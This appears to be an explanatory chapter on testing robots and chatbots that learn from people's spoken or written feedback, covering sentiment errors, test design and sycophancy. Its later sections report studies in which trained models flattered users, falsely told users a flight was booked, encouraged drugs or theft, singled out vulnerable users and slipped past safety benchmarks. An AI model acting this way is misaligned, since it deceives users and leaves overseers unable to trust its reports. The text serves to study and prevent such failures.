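The designer starts with a few hundred remarks from real sessions, in the order people made them, with the questions and small talk left in. Two people who have watched the runs label each remark as praise, complaint or neither, and the designer compares the software's labels with theirs. Removing the questions and small talk would make the test too easy. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini found about twice as large a share of the feedback in short excerpts as in whole conversations.

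An evaluation should count errors on praise and errors on complaints separately. If 70 per cent of remarks are praise, a program that calls everything praise is right 70 per cent of the time. The games that Sumers and colleagues recorded were also skewed towards positive scores, averaging 8.53 before the researchers balanced the set and 1.09 afterwards.

A language model that does the scoring must be tested on examples that are not in its prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a program that grades how far a chatbot's answer agrees with the user. They collected 126 difficult cases, put 27 in the prompt and tested the program on the other 99, where it matched the experts' judgement 92.9 per cent of the time.

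If 20 of 200 labelled remarks are misread, the true error rate is probably between 7 and 15 per cent. That is precise enough for an average across teachers, but not for individual teachers. If 2 of 20 remarks from one teacher are misread, the error rate for that teacher could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent.

The people who label the remarks may make the same mistakes as the software, such as taking a sarcastic "lovely" as praise. Playing some recordings back to the teacher and asking what she meant will catch these mistakes. The check also ignores how strong the praise or criticism is, so software that gives "okay" and "wonderful" the same score can still get every sign right.

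### Targets

To check whether the learner identified the target of each remark, the same people mark the stretch of the recording that the remark is about and tick the features it concerns. The list of features also needs the options "something not listed" and "nothing the robot did". The designer then counts how often the learner gave most of its credit to the stretch and features they marked.

Another test, which needs no labels, is to pair the same remark with a different run. "Good job" should credit whatever the learner did in the new run, while "I don't like the rug getting wet" should have the same effect after any run. If the credit for "good job" stays the same, the learner is ignoring its own behaviour.

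If a language model writes the test remarks, say 50 complaints about the vase, a single complaint may be about several things at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write messages that were each meant to use one tactic on a chatbot, such as flattery or hostility, and then had two other models examine 210 of them without seeing the labels. Both models found the intended tactic in 76 per cent of the messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23 per cent.

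Onlookers and language models also share common sense, so both may wrongly conclude that the teacher can't have meant the old wooden bowl. Their agreement will then hide the mistake.

### A reward known in advance

The designer can avoid guessing what a teacher wants by assigning her preferences, as Sumers and colleagues did with their codes of colours and shapes. For the tea robot, each volunteer could get a card with weights such as −4 for the vase and −6 for a spill. After the lesson, the learner chooses routes in rooms it hasn't seen, and the designer uses the card's weights to add up the reward.

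Testing in new rooms matters because a learner can make the right choice with the wrong weights. The robot that attributed the criticism to its sharp turn then chose the left-hand route, but it also gave the rug a weight of −9.4. In a room with a big rug and no vase, it would make a long detour to avoid the rug, which the teacher doesn't mind.

For comparison, one learner should get no remarks, and another should get remarks from a teacher with a different card. If the second does nearly as well as the real learner, the real learner is relying on what all the cards have in common, such as a reward for delivering tea, and the remarks add little.

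An easy first test uses a simulated teacher, a program that talks exactly as the learner assumes. If the learner can't recover the weights from the program's remarks, the code has a bug or the lesson is too short, but success shows only that the code works.

A volunteer given a card of wishes will talk about what is on the card, but at home she would leave out whatever she takes for granted. If every card uses only the learner's feature list, the check also can't reveal that the list is too short. A few cards should therefore contain a wish the learner can't represent with those features, such as "the rug is fine unless the cup is full".

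### Unfamiliar speakers and live sessions

If one person's remarks appear in both the training data and the test data, the learner can score well by recognising her. It might learn, for example, that the person who writes "magenta" wants pink squares. The designer should therefore put all of a person's remarks in one set or the other, and check the score for each new speaker, since a good average can hide poor scores for a few people. Even then, the test speakers may talk like the training speakers if all of them were recruited from one site. A learner that adapts to a single owner needs a different split, with her earlier remarks used for training and her later ones for testing.

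The live session comes last. Replayed remarks don't change in response to the learner's mistakes, and all three of Sumers and colleagues' programs scored higher with live teachers. A replay can also make a learner look better than it is, because a robot that would pace in front of a door to collect praise can do so only when someone is there to give it. If the live teachers have cards too, the designer can plot how much they praise the learner against how much reward it earns.

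Live tests are expensive, so they are usually small. If 2 per cent of people react to the learner in some unusual way, a test with 50 teachers has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. With about 150 teachers, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

### What a wrong sign costs

Suppose the software reverses the sign of a score a fraction p of the time, at random, whatever the remark is about. Remarks that should average m will then average

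(1 − p)·m + p·(−m) = (1 − 2p)·m

With p = 0.2, the signal shrinks to 60 per cent of its original size. The scatter in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of remarks, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many remarks to detect the weaker signal as reliably.

| Share of signs reversed | Signal left | Remarks needed, compared with perfect signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
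| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Say a feature is worth 5 points on the sentiment scale, and single scores scatter around that with a standard deviation of 15. If every sign is correct, it takes 36 remarks for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If a fifth of the signs are reversed, it takes 100, or about 107 counting the scatter that the reversals add. This added scatter matters more when the scores are precise. With a standard deviation of 5, the same reversals would raise the number from 4 to 18.

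Random reversals don't change what the learner ends up preferring. The tea teacher's weights of −4, 0, −6 and +10 become −2.4, 0, −3.6 and +6, and the learner still prefers the left-hand route. But a learner that assumes a variance of 1/2 will be overconfident in its weights after a handful of remarks. To catch this, the designer can have the learner predict each score before it reads the remark. If the predictions miss by much more than the assumed spread, the assumed variance is too small.

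### Errors that do not average out

The arithmetic above fails if the errors depend on what a remark is about or who is speaking. The speaker in the politeness example, who cares equally about truth and kindness, calls a bad run "terrible" 25 per cent of the time and "not bad" or "great" the rest of the time. If software scores her wording as −1 or +1, her bad runs average +0.5 and her good runs nearly +1. After a thousand remarks, the learner will only be more certain that she likes both good and bad runs.

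Dialect and language differences also cause systematic errors. Software that misreads a speaker's idiom will misread it every time she uses it, probably on similar occasions. If a translation program turns her mild complaints into neutral phrases, the system will count none of them as criticism.

When several people share a robot, the person whose remarks the software interprets most accurately has the most influence. Suppose one person dislikes the robot using the hall (−4), another likes it (+8), and they comment equally often. The average is +2. If the software mistakes praise for criticism, or the reverse, in 5 per cent of the first person's remarks and 35 per cent of the second's, their weights shrink to −3.6 and +2.4. The average becomes −0.6, so the robot stays out of the hall. A designer who has measured both error rates can recover −4 and +8 by dividing each person's weight by 1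 − 2p, where p is that person's error rate, but this works only if the errors are random within each person's remarks.

### Measured differences between groups

Few studies measure how such differences affect a learner. The evidence includes the gap in sarcasm detection between Indian and British English, and some findings on teaching habits. In Loftin and colleagues' studies, reward-focused teaching was far more common in a group that included members of dog-training forums than among Mechanical Turk workers. A learner that interpreted silence the way the forum members meant it would misread most of the other teachers.

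Praise for chatbots also means different things in different datasets. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, unlike Chatbot Arena, the requests that led to praise were better written than the average request. A model that learned from WildChat to treat praise as a sign of a good answer would often misread praise from jailbreakers in Chatbot Arena.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much three groups of raters liked agreement. They took the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

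| Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| people in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the last column matters most. In that column, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement, while the people in five countries slightly preferred the opposite. The groups also judged different answers under different instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to the people alone. Both groups chose between answers rather than making remarks, and neither this comparison nor Liu and colleagues' separates speakers by dialect or politeness.

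### When approval becomes the goal

A learner can fail even if it reads every remark correctly, by learning to do whatever wins approval. The best-known form in chatbots is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need to hear something else.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training makes it grow. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is a reward learned from people's choices between answers, and β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and people prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it 55 per cent of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by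 0.55/0.45, or 1.22:

| Training pressure β | Model that agrees 20% of the time at first | Model that agrees 1% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 36% |

Collecting more choices only measures the 55 per cent more exactly, so it doesn't help. A model that hardly ever agrees with falsehoods changes much less. Shapira and colleagues also show that averages can mislead. Even if agreeing answers get lower rewards on average, a few with very high rewards can dominate the result under strong training.

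Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw growth of this kind, though much smaller, in a model with 3 billion parameters. The reward came from a language model that graded answers by a written rubric for a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement, and the one for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They compared these models with others whose rubrics favoured the opposite value. The gap in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. They had picked the 20 values most likely to have this effect, and 20 random values moved agreement in both directions. Still, a designer who asks a language model to score how "supportive" an answer is should read the rubric first.

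### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's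 earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch and went with the users' approval. A live test can't catch this kind of failure if it also measures success by approval.

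### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the Llama model on these ratings with KTO, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

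In one setting, the model had to book a flight, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it well if it encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

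The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users behave like this, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users but give everyone else sensible advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

The usual safeguards did poorly. Adding safety datasets, even as up to 75 per cent of the training data, did not prevent much of the harm, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, published tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. The model's stated reasons were no help either, since they nearly always justified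 the harmful replies as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what a model will learn from such users but not how common they are. They also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

### How far this applies to remarks

OpenAI's account and Williams and colleagues' experiments don't involve training on written remarks, but they are closely related to it if a designer reduces each remark to a good or bad mark. Liu and colleagues' KTO training used the same method with words in place of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the praise for jailbroken answers in their data could also reward bad behaviour.

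Learning only from complaints would remove the reward for flattery but not for concealment. The booking model lied to avoid a thumbs-down. Similarly, a tea robot that learns only from complaints could pull a mat over a stain, because people don't complain about spills they haven't seen.

Remarks that name their target are safer to learn from. "You said it was booked and it isn't" identifies what to fix, and if a system ignores bare praise, the model gains less from being charming. A learner that treats remarks as evidence about fixed weights also has no reason to seek praise for its own sake, but that evidence can still be misleading. If the robot says "I took extra care with your beautiful rug" before the teacher comments, some of her praise is for the compliment, and the regression will credit it to the route.

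### Remedies and their results

The most promising results so far come from training signals that don't depend on the user's approval alone. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to give advice about personal conflicts. A frozen copy of the model lists the other people a situation affects and predicts which answers the user and each of those people would find unacceptable. Training then favours answers that all of them would accept over answers that any of them would reject.

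The share of users' stated intentions to do harm that the models endorsed fell from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent. When readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent, which still leaves much to fix. A language model did the grading. Some trained models began answering as if they were one of the injured parties, and needed another round of training to stop.

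Shapira and colleagues mathematically derive a different remedy, a penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the trained model as little as possible. Using it requires a program that can reliably tell when an answer agrees with the user.

Calibration to a particular teacher needs a separate check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. Another person's profile made little difference. The users were invented, but a designer who puts a teacher's past remarks in the prompt can make the same comparison with and without them.

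### Symptoms, causes and checks

These are the signs to look for when a learner is already in use. Each has other possible causes, so the last column gives a check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| weights stay near zero after many remarks | the software reverses many signs, or counts neutral remarks as zeros | compare the scores with hand labels |
| the robot avoids something harmless that it did just before a complaint | credit goes to the last action | have the teacher mark the moment on a recording |
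| "good job" has the same effect after any run | the learner ignores its own behaviour | swap the run and keep the remark |
| good choices at home, odd ones in a new room | two features always occurred together | try a run with only one of them |
| the teacher repeats a complaint, more bluntly each time | the feature is missing from the list | ask her, with "something else" as an option |
| the learner is sure of itself but keeps mispredicting her next score | the assumed variance is too small | compare the errors with the assumed spread |
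| it works for some people and not for others | politeness, dialect or language affects the scores | measure the error rate for each speaker |
| good results on replays, poor ones live | the learner's choices lead to situations that the recordings don't cover | hold live sessions with known rewards |
| the robot goes in circles, or spills tea and wipes it up | it adds up praise as reward | set the discount factor to 0 and see whether the loop stops |
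| praise rises but the known reward doesn't | the learner is winning approval | have someone who can see everything the learner did judge the same runs |
| good averages and a few alarming conversations | the learner treats some users differently | send the same request with different user descriptions |
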